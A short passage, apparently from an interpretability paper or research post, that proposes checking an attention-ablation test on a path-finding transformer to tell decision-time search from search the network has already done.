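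Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding transformer would be a better check of the ablation than any Sokoban agent, because it uses attention and is known to trace routes backward. An experimenter could block its last token from attending to one node on the route at a time, as Fang and Rajan did with places in a maze. The block should cause errors at nodes that the last token finds step by step. If it causes few errors at nodes in the segments that other tokens prepare, the test can detect a search at decision time but not one the network has already done.
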